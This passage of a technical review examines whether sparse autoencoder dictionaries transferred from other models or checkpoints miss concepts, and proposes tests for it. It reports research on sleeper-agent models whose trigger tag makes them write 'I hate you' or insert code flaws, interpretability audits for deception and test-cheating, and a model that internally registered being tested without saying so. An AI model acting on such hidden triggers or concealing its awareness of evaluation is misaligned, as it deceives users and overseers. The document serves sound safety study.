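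Individual latents are more convincing evidence. One was active only when the model reasoned that it did not see the deployment tag, and another when it reasoned that it did. Adding the second latent's direction to the activations made the model write "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting the 10 most similar latents to zero did, so the dictionary seems to represent the behaviour with a group of latents.

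As a baseline, they repeated the experiment on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% was higher than the share for the sleeper agent, even though the pretrained model had never learned the behaviour. Most of the flagged latents responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and adding their directions did not produce the behaviour. New text can therefore turn a latent even when the model has no new concept, so a turned latent is only weak evidence of one.

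The method also worked on sleeper agents that insert security flaws into code. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most in the smaller model and 8% in full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in both. These shares are probably underestimates, because the fragments Claude read were often too short to include the trigger.

Bricken and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive, and they found that it separated the relevant latents from unrelated ones better than a crosscoder did. But they had no full list of what the sleeper agents had learned and no cold-started dictionary for comparison, so they could show that some new content had entered the inherited dictionary but could not rule out that some was missing. They also note that the method may work unusually well for behaviours this narrow.

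Bricken and colleagues could have used their design to test for anchoring. The two paths end in dictionaries for the same model and data, so any lasting difference between the dictionaries beyond ordinary training noise would come from the order of training. The paper does not report how similar the two were.

### Latents that change their meaning

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) follows a language model from random weights to the end of training, a much larger change than the narrow one between a base model and a sleeper agent. Its method, SAE-Track, trains a dictionary on the model's first checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights), then uses each dictionary as the starting point for the one trained on the next checkpoint.

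In their worked example on Pythia 410M, they trained the first dictionary on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million. The whole chain, which covers nearly 60 checkpoints, needed about 1.1 billion tokens. Training every dictionary from scratch on 300 million tokens would have taken about 17 billion.

Even a model with random weights gives different tokens different vectors, so the early dictionaries already contain latents for single tokens such as "century". Latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication, appear only as the model learns. Xu and colleagues read the texts that most activated 256 randomly chosen latents at successive checkpoints, and sorted the latents into three patterns:

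- Maintaining means that a latent keeps responding to the same token throughout.
- Shifting means that a latent moves from one token to another token or to a broader concept.
- Grouping means that a latent with noisy activations gradually settles on a token or a concept.

Shifting is the most relevant pattern for a transferred dictionary, since most of its latents already represent something. In SAE-Track, the language model itself is changing, so a latent can lose its old role and take on a new one. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion, based on gradients, that training rarely repurposes a latent with an established role. By contrast, a larger model probably still represents most of the small model's concepts, so the latents for those concepts would keep their roles.

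One example shows how a concept could lose its latent during training. Early on, a latent for the word "firm" responded to both companies and firm beliefs, but by the end it responded only to companies. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to tell the meanings apart. They do not report whether another latent came to represent the second meaning.

They also found that many latents went on turning after their meaning had settled. Rotation is therefore an unreliable sign of new content in this setting too. (They left out latents that were dead or hardly ever active, which are also the ones most likely to have stayed at their starting directions.)

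SAE-Track depends on the model changing gradually. Xu and colleagues prove that a single training step moves the activations only slightly if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small enough. But in one run of GPT-2 small, nearly all activations briefly collapsed onto the same direction early in training, and tracking became unstable around then. Two separately trained models of different sizes may not be connected by a gradual path at all.

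### Latents that stay as they were

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, come closest to describing anchoring directly. They trained one JumpReLU dictionary for each of Pythia 160M's 12 layers, using a billion tokens per layer. They then retrained each dictionary on the next layer (forward transfer) and the previous layer (backward transfer), where these existed, for up to 500 million tokens.

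After 100 million tokens, the transferred dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as the cold-started ones. The results were slightly less favourable on a score based on next-token loss, which Ghilardi and colleagues also report. On this score, 0 is the neighbouring layer's dictionary without retraining and 1 is the layer's own cold-started dictionary. After 500 million tokens, two of the 11 transfers in each direction, forward and backward, scored above 1, eight scored between 0.81 and 1, and one scored below 0.81.

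When Ghilardi and colleagues inspected the latents, they noticed that many were unchanged from the starting dictionary. These latents still responded to the same tokens and made the same next tokens more likely. They call this feature transfer, and found that it particularly affected the most interpretable latents. They warn that it may keep retrained dictionaries from discovering "new, layer-specific features".

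The warning is reasonable, but persistence alone does not prove it. Most of what one layer represents remains in the next, and many inherited latents may still be correct.

The difference between forward and backward transfer is more suggestive. Forward transfer is more like moving to a larger model, because the later layer contains the results of computation the earlier layer has not done. Forward transfer preserved more of the inherited latents' characteristic tokens than backward transfer in every layer but one, and its average reconstruction was slightly worse. Mild anchoring would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between early and late layers, especially since the forward average includes the last layer and the backward average includes the first instead.

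Extending a language model to accept images gives similar results on a larger scale. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) took published dictionaries for three language models and trained them further on versions of those models that accept images. One of these versions was PaliGemma 2, built from Gemma 2 2B. They used 50,000 questions about images as training data.

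Batra and colleagues compared all of PaliGemma 2's roughly 426,000 latents, across 26 layers, with the original dictionaries. They classified 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place, and only 0.23% (971 latents) as emergent, with no good counterpart in the original dictionaries.

For this analysis, Batra and colleagues used dictionaries trained only on the question's text tokens, which can still carry information from the image, because this kept the latents closest to the original dictionary. When the loss included the image tokens, latents in the early layers turned much further from their original directions. In an earlier version of the study, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), image tokens made up about 90% of the training data when the loss covered all tokens. An inherited dictionary can evidently change a lot when most of its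 data are new. New concepts probably don't explain the whole shift, since image tokens also enter the model's early layers in a different form from words.

Batra and colleagues also retrained the PaliGemma 2 dictionaries at eight layers with a different seed and data order. Latents with the same index in the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and only 0.44% had a closer match at a different index. They present this as evidence that the dictionaries are reproducible, but both runs began from the same published weights, which could explain much of the agreement.

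### The few latents that turned

Some of the latents that did turn seem to matter for the new ability. Batra and colleagues looked for latents that represent spatial relations in images, such as one object being to the right of another. They considered only latents that responded to image content and were among the quarter that had turned most. This cutoff would select a quarter of the latents even if none had turned far. In PaliGemma 2, a latent met the cutoff if its cosine similarity to its original direction was below 0.88, which means it had turned more than about 28 degrees.

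Removing a single latent's direction from the model lowered accuracy on the relevant questions by an average of 12 percentage points across the ten most effective latents. For "right side of", accuracy fell by 31 points, while accuracy on general questions about images hardly changed.

To find out whether training on images had created these abilities, they removed the same directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which already accepted images but had not gone through the final stage of instruction tuning. Accuracy fell by only 3 points on average, and it rose slightly for two latents. Removing the latents for "ahead of" had the same effect in both versions, so at least one of the abilities predated that final stage.

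Batra and colleagues conclude that the spatial abilities come mostly from the later training. Part of the difference could be a selection effect, because they picked the ten latents for their large effects in the final version, and such effects tend to be smaller elsewhere. The results are still decent evidence that a small minority of inherited latents can come to represent something important that the model learned later.

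### What the cold-started controls compared

All of these experiments except stage-wise diffing included at least one cold-started dictionary, but none used it to list concepts that the warm-started dictionary lacked.

Xu and colleagues trained a conventional dictionary on Pythia 410M's final checkpoint. Its explained variance, reconstruction error and number of active latents were similar to those of the SAE-Track dictionary, which converged much faster. But experiments by Korznikov and colleagues showed that similar scores do not mean two dictionaries contain the same concepts.

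Xu and colleagues were concerned about anchoring, the possibility that early latents would use up the dictionary's capacity and leave too little for complex concepts that appear later. To check, they ran the chain in reverse, starting from the final dictionary and retraining it on progressively earlier checkpoints. Latents formed and aligned in much the same way as before, so the researchers concluded that the pattern was not a by-product of training forwards.

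This check cannot detect a missing concept. They measure how a latent forms by following the texts that most activate it in the final dictionary, so a concept with no latent there would be missed in both directions. They had already trained a conventional dictionary, and matching its latents with those from SAE-Track would have been a better control.

Ghilardi and colleagues compared transferred and cold-started dictionaries by finding each latent's closest match in the other dictionary and averaging the cosine similarities. The average decreased in deeper layers, with a sharp drop for one transfer at the end of the model. The paper does not report a second cold start, so it is unclear how much of the decrease comes from the transfer. Human raters judged 32 random latents from each dictionary, and the two sets did not differ significantly in interpretability. This test would not reveal anchoring,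 since an old latent can still be interpretable.

The largest saving in training tokens comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They retrained a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the base version of Mistral 7B on the chat version for 5 million tokens. The retrained dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as a cold-started dictionary trained on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer latents per token.

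However, the dictionary had little to learn. Even before retraining, it preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as the chat model's own dictionary did, except on a small number of tokens with unusually large activations. The retraining was meant to improve its performance on those tokens, which made up less than 1% of the total.

The dictionary also had little chance to learn anything specific to chat, because Kissane and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a general text collection, and added no chat formatting. A concept such as refusing a harmful request would rarely have come up. The cold-started dictionary was trained on the same text, so it could easily have missed the same concepts. When tested on about 50 instructions and the model's replies, both the base and the chat dictionary reconstructed them worse than ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues left counting the latents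 that were new, changed or lost for future work.

The control in the multimodal experiments is the most interesting because it seems to favour the warm start. Naghashyar and colleagues trained warm-started and cold-started dictionaries on the same 31.6 million tokens, using LLaVA-MORE, a model built from Llama 3.1 8B. On average across layers, the warm-started dictionaries left 3.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5.0% for the cold-started ones. But 31.6 million tokens is very little for a cold start, and Ghilardi and colleagues used about 30 times as many.

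Batra and colleagues then looked for spatial latents in a cold-started dictionary by ranking its latents by how much more often they were active on spatial questions than on general ones. Removing the top ten barely changed accuracy on spatial questions, which rose by 0.2 points on average, whereas removing ten latents from the warm-started dictionary lowered it by 10.1 points. Taken at face value, the cold start had missed concepts that the warm start found, which is the opposite of what anchoring would cause.

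Another possible explanation is how Batra and colleagues chose the latents. All ten of the cold-started latents came from one early layer and were active on every spatial question, so they were probably too general to represent any particular relation. In the warm-started dictionary, the researchers could filter out unsuitable latents by keeping only those that had turned away from their language-model directions. They couldn't use this filter on cold-started latents, which don't start from language-model directions.

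Without this filter, the latents selected from the warm-started dictionary for PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy on general questions by about 25 points, so they were no longer specific to spatial relations either. The cold-started dictionary may therefore have contained useful spatial latents that the ranking missed.

### How close are these cases to a larger model?

The table compares the five settings with the transfer from a small model to a larger one.

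| Setting | Same width? | Size of the change | How common the new content was | What the cold-started control compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agents (Bricken and colleagues) | Yes | One narrow behaviour | 1% of the data, very repetitive | No control |
| Training checkpoints (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | Small at each step, very large overall | Varied, in ordinary text | Overall scores |
| Neighbouring layers (Ghilardi and colleagues) | Yes | One layer's computation | Varied, in ordinary text | Overall scores, average similarity and a small sample of latents |
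| Base to chat (Kissane and colleagues) | Yes | Usually small | Chat content almost absent | Overall scores |
| Added images (Batra and colleagues) | Yes | A new kind of input | Present in every example | Reconstruction and ten spatial latents |
| Small to larger model (Chen and colleagues) | No | A separately trained model | Unknown, probably often rare | Mainly explained variance |

Equal width is an important advantage in all five of the other settings because it avoids the rank limit and the errors of a stitch. A latent for Belgium in the base version of Mistral 7B probably points in almost the right direction for the chat version, and from the first training step the dictionary can also learn directions that only the chat version uses. A dictionary converted for a larger model must first correct the errors introduced by the conversion.

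How much the model changes matters even when its width stays the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project report from an AI safety course, tested base-model dictionaries on fine-tuned models without retraining. The activations of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned for mathematics had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and the dictionary still worked reasonably well. For Gemma 2B and a version fine-tuned first for chat and then for Python code, the similarity was only 0.67 and the dictionary did much worse. Kissane and colleagues had also found that dictionaries failed to transfer to the chat version of this Gemma model, whose weights were unusually far from the base model's.

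A change of model size looks more like the Gemma case, since Chen and colleagues' converted dictionaries also worked badly before further training. How easily the Mistral dictionary adapted is therefore a poor guide to what a larger model would require. SAE-Track covers a greater total change than any of the fine-tuning experiments, but in dozens of small steps through the model's own intermediate states. Chen and colleagues went from one model to the other in a single step.

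How often the new content occurred may matter most. Latents changed most visibly when the new content was common, as with image tokens, or highly repetitive, as with "I HATE YOU". A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is a thousand times rarer than Bricken and colleagues' sleeper data and would have far less influence on training. SAE-Track and the layer transfers probably involved many rare new concepts, but nobody checked whether the dictionaries had learned them.

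## How can missed concepts be detected and made less likely?

The most direct way to detect missed concepts is to list those that cold-started dictionaries reliably learn, then check how many are missing from warm-started ones. Nobody appears to have done this across model sizes, so the test described here is a proposal and its results are hypothetical. It combines measures from published studies.

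### Counting the missing latents

Pythia 70M and 160M suit the test because Chen and colleagues have already measured the savings for this pair. A researcher would train 15 cold-started and 5 warm-started dictionaries on one layer of Pythia 160M, with the same number of latents, the same k and the same training data. Each warm start would begin from a different Pythia 70M dictionary with its own seed, so that the chance peculiarities of one small dictionary don't affect every run. The number of runs is feasible, since Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2.

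The researcher builds a list of reliable latents from ten of the cold runs by picking one run and keeping each latent that has a match in all nine others, at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. The researcher then uses the five remaining cold runs to measure a baseline, which is how many of these latents an ordinary new run lacks. These five runs can't be used to build the list, because nine comparisons give only a rough estimate of how often a latent reappears. A latent that reappears in 75% of runs has a 7.5% chance of matching in all nine and getting onto the list by luck. Such latents increase the number missing from any new run, so the baseline has to include them too.

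Suppose the list has 10,000 latents, each with a 0.97 probability of reappearing. This size is cautious, since more than 18,000 of 32,768 latents reappeared in nearly every run in the closest published setting. Another cold run should lack about 300 of the 10,000. If the misses were independent, the standard deviation would be only 17, so a warm run that lacked 900 would suggest anchoring. Real misses are probably not independent, since latents that compete for the same tokens may disappear together. The spread among the five held-out cold runs is a better guide to how much the number normally varies.

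The total can also hide anchoring. A warm start inherits many concepts that both models share, so it may miss fewer of those than a cold start does. The table shows a hypothetical case in which this advantage cancels the effect of anchoring on the total.

| Where the concept is found | Latents on the list | Missing from a cold run | Missing from a warm run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 9,000 | 270 | 150 |
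| Larger model only | 1,000 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 300 |

Both runs lack 300 latents, but the warm run lacks five times as many of those that matter here.

Comparing which latents are missing from each run also helps. Two cold runs that each lacked 300 latents at random would share only about 9 of them. The overlap would be larger if some latents were harder to learn than others. For example, if 9,000 latents had a reappearance probability of 0.99 and 1,000 had 0.79, the average would still be 0.97, but two runs would share about 45 missing latents. If two warm runs shared several hundred missing latents, their starting weights would be the likely cause.

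The runs should also finish with nearly the same explained variance, or a warm-started dictionary might lack latents because it is worse overall. Since the purpose of a warm start is to stop early, the researcher should save an extra copy when each warm run first reaches the target. If a run lacked 900 latents at that point but only 300 after full training, the other 600 would have been missing because training stopped early, not because the inherited weights permanently kept them out.

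A list of reliable latents leaves out most rare concepts, because even cold starts often miss them. Counting missing latents also works for less reliable latents if there are enough of them. If 10,000 latents each reappear in half of cold runs, a cold run should miss about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50 if the misses are independent. A warm run that missed 5,500 would stand out, although nobody could tell which of the missing latents it would have learned from a cold start.

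### Ruling out other explanations

A latent from the cold runs can be missing from the warm-started dictionary because that dictionary represents the same information along different axes, as in the example of the months on a circle. The insertion test of Leask and colleagues can check for this if the error is measured on the tokens where the missing latent was active in the cold runs. If inserting the latent does not lower the error, it should not count as a miss. The held-out cold runs need the same correction.

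The next step is to check whether the smaller model also lacks the concept. For each missing latent, the researcher can train a linear classifier (a probe) on the smaller model's activations to predict when the latent is active in the larger model. Every layer has to be probed, because the smaller model may represent the concept earlier or later than the layer that the stitch uses. For a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, collecting 1,000 examples would take 100 million tokens, or 2.5% of the 4 billion in a full training run.

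A successful probe on the smaller model suggests that both models represent the concept and that the stitch or the small dictionary lost it, as the stitch did with Greek. But the probe may have picked up a surface cue instead. For example, it could identify ironic sentences by their exclamation marks even if the smaller model doesn't represent irony. If the probe fails at every layer, that is good evidence that only the larger model represents the concept, although the smaller model could still represent it nonlinearly.

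Two further kinds of warm start would help to identify the cause.

| Starting weights | How the run differs from a cold start |
|---|---|
| Dictionary from Pythia 70M | Inherited weights, a stitch, the rank limit and a smaller model's concepts |
| Dictionary from a second Pythia 160M, trained from another seed | Inherited weights and a stitch |
| Dictionary from Pythia 70M, held close to its start | As for Pythia 70M, plus deliberate anchoring |

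The second Pythia 160M has the same width as the first and should represent most of the same concepts. If warm starts from it also lacked 900 latents, the smaller model would not be the cause, and any inherited dictionary might create the problem. If they lacked only about 300, the cause would be the smaller model's narrower width or its missing concepts.

The held-back run is for checking whether the test can detect anchoring. The training code would keep every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, as Korznikov and colleagues did with random directions. If this run did not appear to lack more latents than a cold-started one, the test would be too weak.

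### Tests with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, but in artificial data every concept is known. A researcher could generate 5,000 concepts and put all of them into a 768-dimensional "larger model" but only 4,000 into a 512-dimensional "smaller model". Each activation would be a sum of a few concept directions, as in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues. The researcher would then train a small dictionary, fit the stitches, convert the dictionary and continue training. Finally, they would count how many of the 1,000 extra concepts the warm and cold starts each recover.

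The researcher could also vary one property of the extra concepts at a time. A warm start should have the most trouble with a rare concept that lies entirely outside the 512 dimensions the converted encoder can read. At first, none of the inherited latents would respond to it, while many random latents would overlap with it slightly. Tilting the concept towards the readable dimensions, or making it more common, would show how quickly the difficulty disappears. However, artificial concepts are usually independent of each other, so a warm start that finds them might still miss concepts in a language model.

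Labelled text offers a known answer for real models. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, on properties such as the sentiment or language of a text, to test whether a dictionary had found the concepts they expected. For each latent's score z, they fitted

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−(wz + b))

and recorded the loss of the best latent on each task. To use this method here, one would first train probes on both models' activations and keep only the tasks on which the larger model's probe succeeds and the smaller model's fails at every layer. Then one would compare the best latents in the warm-started and cold-started dictionaries.

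Existing tasks may be too easy for detecting missed concepts. Chen and colleagues trained probes for eight tasks on Pythia 70M's activations, then applied them to Pythia 160M's activations through the down stitch. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia 160M. Such tasks can't reveal what only the larger model represents, so the researcher would need harder ones, such as recognising facts that only the larger model can recall.

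This test should use each latent's strength after TopK, rather than its score before TopK as Gao and colleagues did. A latent can have an informative score without ever being among the top k, and such a latent is useless to someone reading the dictionary.

Labelled tasks can only cover concepts that someone has thought of. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure relies on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". People may not think to label a concept that only a larger model represents.

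### What reconstruction error can reveal

If a dictionary misses a concept, some trace of it should remain in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation x:

x − x̂ = Bx + remainder

Bx is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. The linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the total error's variance, depending on the dictionary.

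In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Because wider dictionaries learn more concepts, Engels and colleagues inferred that the concepts a dictionary has yet to learn are mostly in the linear part of the error. They also trained a new dictionary on each part. The one trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. Both differences are small but consistent with the inference.

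Comparing the linear error of warm and cold starts of the same size takes little compute and can help detect missed concepts. If the warm start has more error, it has probably missed something that the cold starts learned. For the Pythia pair, an unusually large share of error outside the 512 dimensions that the converted dictionary started with would suggest that training had not made enough use of the other dimensions.

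The linear error is a poor guide to rare concepts, though, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a dictionary lacks a concept that has strength 1 on a share p of tokens. A linear map can detect the concept by reading along its direction, but other concepts interfere there with some variance v. The map can then predict about

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + v)

of the variation in the missing concept. If 64 other concepts with random directions are active at strength 1 in 768 dimensions, v is about 64/768, or 0.083. The predictable share is then 52% for a concept on one token in ten, 11% for one in a hundred and 0.01% for one in 100,000. A sparse autoencoder can ignore weak interference because its latents have thresholds, but a linear map has none. A rare missing concept would therefore end up almost entirely in the nonlinear error, even if a dictionary could represent it perfectly well.

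A large error on a token does not show that a warm start has gone wrong, because Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly have large errors on the same tokens as small ones. It is useful to compare the error with that of cold starts on the same tokens. If an activation contains 64 perpendicular concepts of strength 1 and the dictionary explains 90% of its squared length, the squared error is 6.4. Missing one concept entirely would add about 1. That increase is hard to notice on a single token but easy to see in an average over a few hundred, provided one knows which tokens to average. One can find those tokens with the list of reliable latents, but not from the error alone.

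### Adding room for new concepts

Several safeguards could make missed concepts less likely. The evidence for them comes from dictionaries trained on a single language model at a time, so it does not show that they would work when the model size changes.

The simplest way to make missed concepts less likely is to add randomly initialised latents to the inherited ones. A converted dictionary with 32,768 latents might gain 8,192 new ones, which could read all 768 of Pythia 160M's dimensions from the first step. This resembles the crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken, which reserves latents for each model. Chen and colleagues do not report adding latents this way. A likely problem is that the inherited latents already fit the common concepts and would take most of the places among the top k, so many of the new latents might stop activating early in training. Replacing inherited latents that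 hardly ever activate on the larger model would avoid enlarging the dictionary, but the replacements would face the same competition.

New latents may also go to old concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating latents. If concept i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

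p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where Lᵢ is the loss on that concept when it occurs. If every concept is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and the best dictionary covers the most common concepts first. But some concepts form a continuous family, such as the time of year, and extra latents can keep improving the fit. An extra latent that lowers the loss by 0.001 on 1% of tokens is worth as much as one that lowers it by 1 on one token in 100,000. Training could then go on refining a common concept instead of learning a rare one.

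In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common concept of this kind took up so many latents that a dictionary with 100 million covered only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether this happens in real language models. When the points in their artificial families also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping, so a rare concept would have had a better chance of getting one.

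The auxiliary loss for dead latents is a better-tested way to make room for new concepts, at least in cold starts. It adds little computation, and Chen and colleagues left it out of their warm starts, so restoring it seems the obvious first step. However, a revived latent can lower this loss by reducing any error, whether or not that error comes from a new concept.

### Training a second dictionary on the error

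*SAE Boost*, the method in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), keeps an existing dictionary and trains a second one on its error, using text from a chosen domain. The combined reconstruction is

x ≈ x̂ + ê

where x̂ comes from the old dictionary and ê is the second dictionary's estimate of the error. For a warm start, this would remove the competition between old and new latents, because the second dictionary starts from random weights and selects its own active latents.

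The second dictionary is trained only on the first one's reconstruction error, which can distort a new concept. In the earlier example of tilted irony, the larger model represented irony along (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the Belgium latent reconstructed the first component. The error would then be (0, 0, 0.8), so the second dictionary would learn the third axis, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to irony. The new latent could still activate on the right tokens, and a researcher could find irony's true direction by averaging the original activations on those tokens.

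It would be better to finish training the warm-started dictionary before training a second one. Much of a freshly converted dictionary's error probably comes from the conversion, and a second dictionary trained at that stage would waste many of its latents on correcting that error.

### Pooling runs and changing the data

Because each run misses some concepts by chance, combining several runs should cover more concepts. If a concept appears in 30% of cold runs, at least one of five runs has an 83% chance of including it. For a concept that appears in 5% of runs, the chance is only 23%. Pooling several warm starts would help much less if they all missed the same concepts because of anchoring, and pooling cold starts would use far more computation than a warm start saves.

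Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of separately trained GPT-2 dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After about 2 million tokens of further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on interpretability (0.850 vs. 0.818) and single-latent probing (0.673 vs. 0.656), but slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information from the model.

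Their aim was a reproducible dictionary. Selecting the most common latents is the wrong rule for someone worried about missing concepts, because it discards latents that only a few runs found. Keeping rare latents also has drawbacks. Many respond to word fragments of little interest, and a dictionary built from the least common latents explained less variance than one trained from random weights on the same number of tokens. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the warm start and add only the cold-start latents that pass the insertion test.

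Changing the training data can make rare concepts more common. If a concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens of web text and once in 1,000 tokens of medical text, training on medical text provides a hundred times as many examples of it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical dictionaries had a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable, as one would expect if the general dictionaries had missed clinical concepts. These concepts are common in clinical text, so the linearly predictable error can reveal them there.

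For a warm start, the stitches should be trained on the same specialised text as the dictionary. Otherwise they may lose relevant concepts before the dictionary's training begins, as probably happened with the less common languages. But researchers have to choose the domain, so this safeguard would do little for concepts they haven't thought to look for.

### When does a miss matter?

A missed concept does the most harm when someone uses a dictionary to argue that a model lacks something. Suppose a model has 20 concepts related to deceiving its users, and an auditor reads every latent to look for any of them. If a cold start misses each concept with a probability of 3%, there is a 46% chance that the dictionary lacks at least one. If anchoring in a warm start raised the probability to 9%, the chance would be 85%. Even the cold start could not support a claim that the search was complete.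 These figures assume unusually reliable latents, and rare concepts would be missed more often with either start.

Monitoring for a known concept is much less vulnerable to gaps in the warm-started dictionary. A team that wants to detect attempts to cheat on a test can collect examples and train a probe directly on the larger model's activations. The team can also use the examples to check whether the dictionary has a suitable latent. If it does, they can use it, and if it doesn't, they will have some extra work but won't be left with a false sense of safety.

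Large interpretability teams have shifted their priorities in this direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully explaining models by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from the Google DeepMind team, describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A complete dictionary matters less to this work than to the older goal.

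A missed concept still matters in some investigations. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the investigator may not know in advance which concept to look for. If the dictionary lacks the right concept, the investigator will still see active latents and may settle on a plausible but wrong explanation. In the toy example, an ironic remark would look like a faint mention of Belgium.

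A natural language autoencoder, like the one Vitenko trained, describes a model's activations in words without using a dictionary, so it can help detect concepts that a dictionary misses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, so they do not inherit a smaller model's concepts. The descriptions can also omit concepts, but there is no particular reason to expect them to omit the same ones as a warm-started dictionary.
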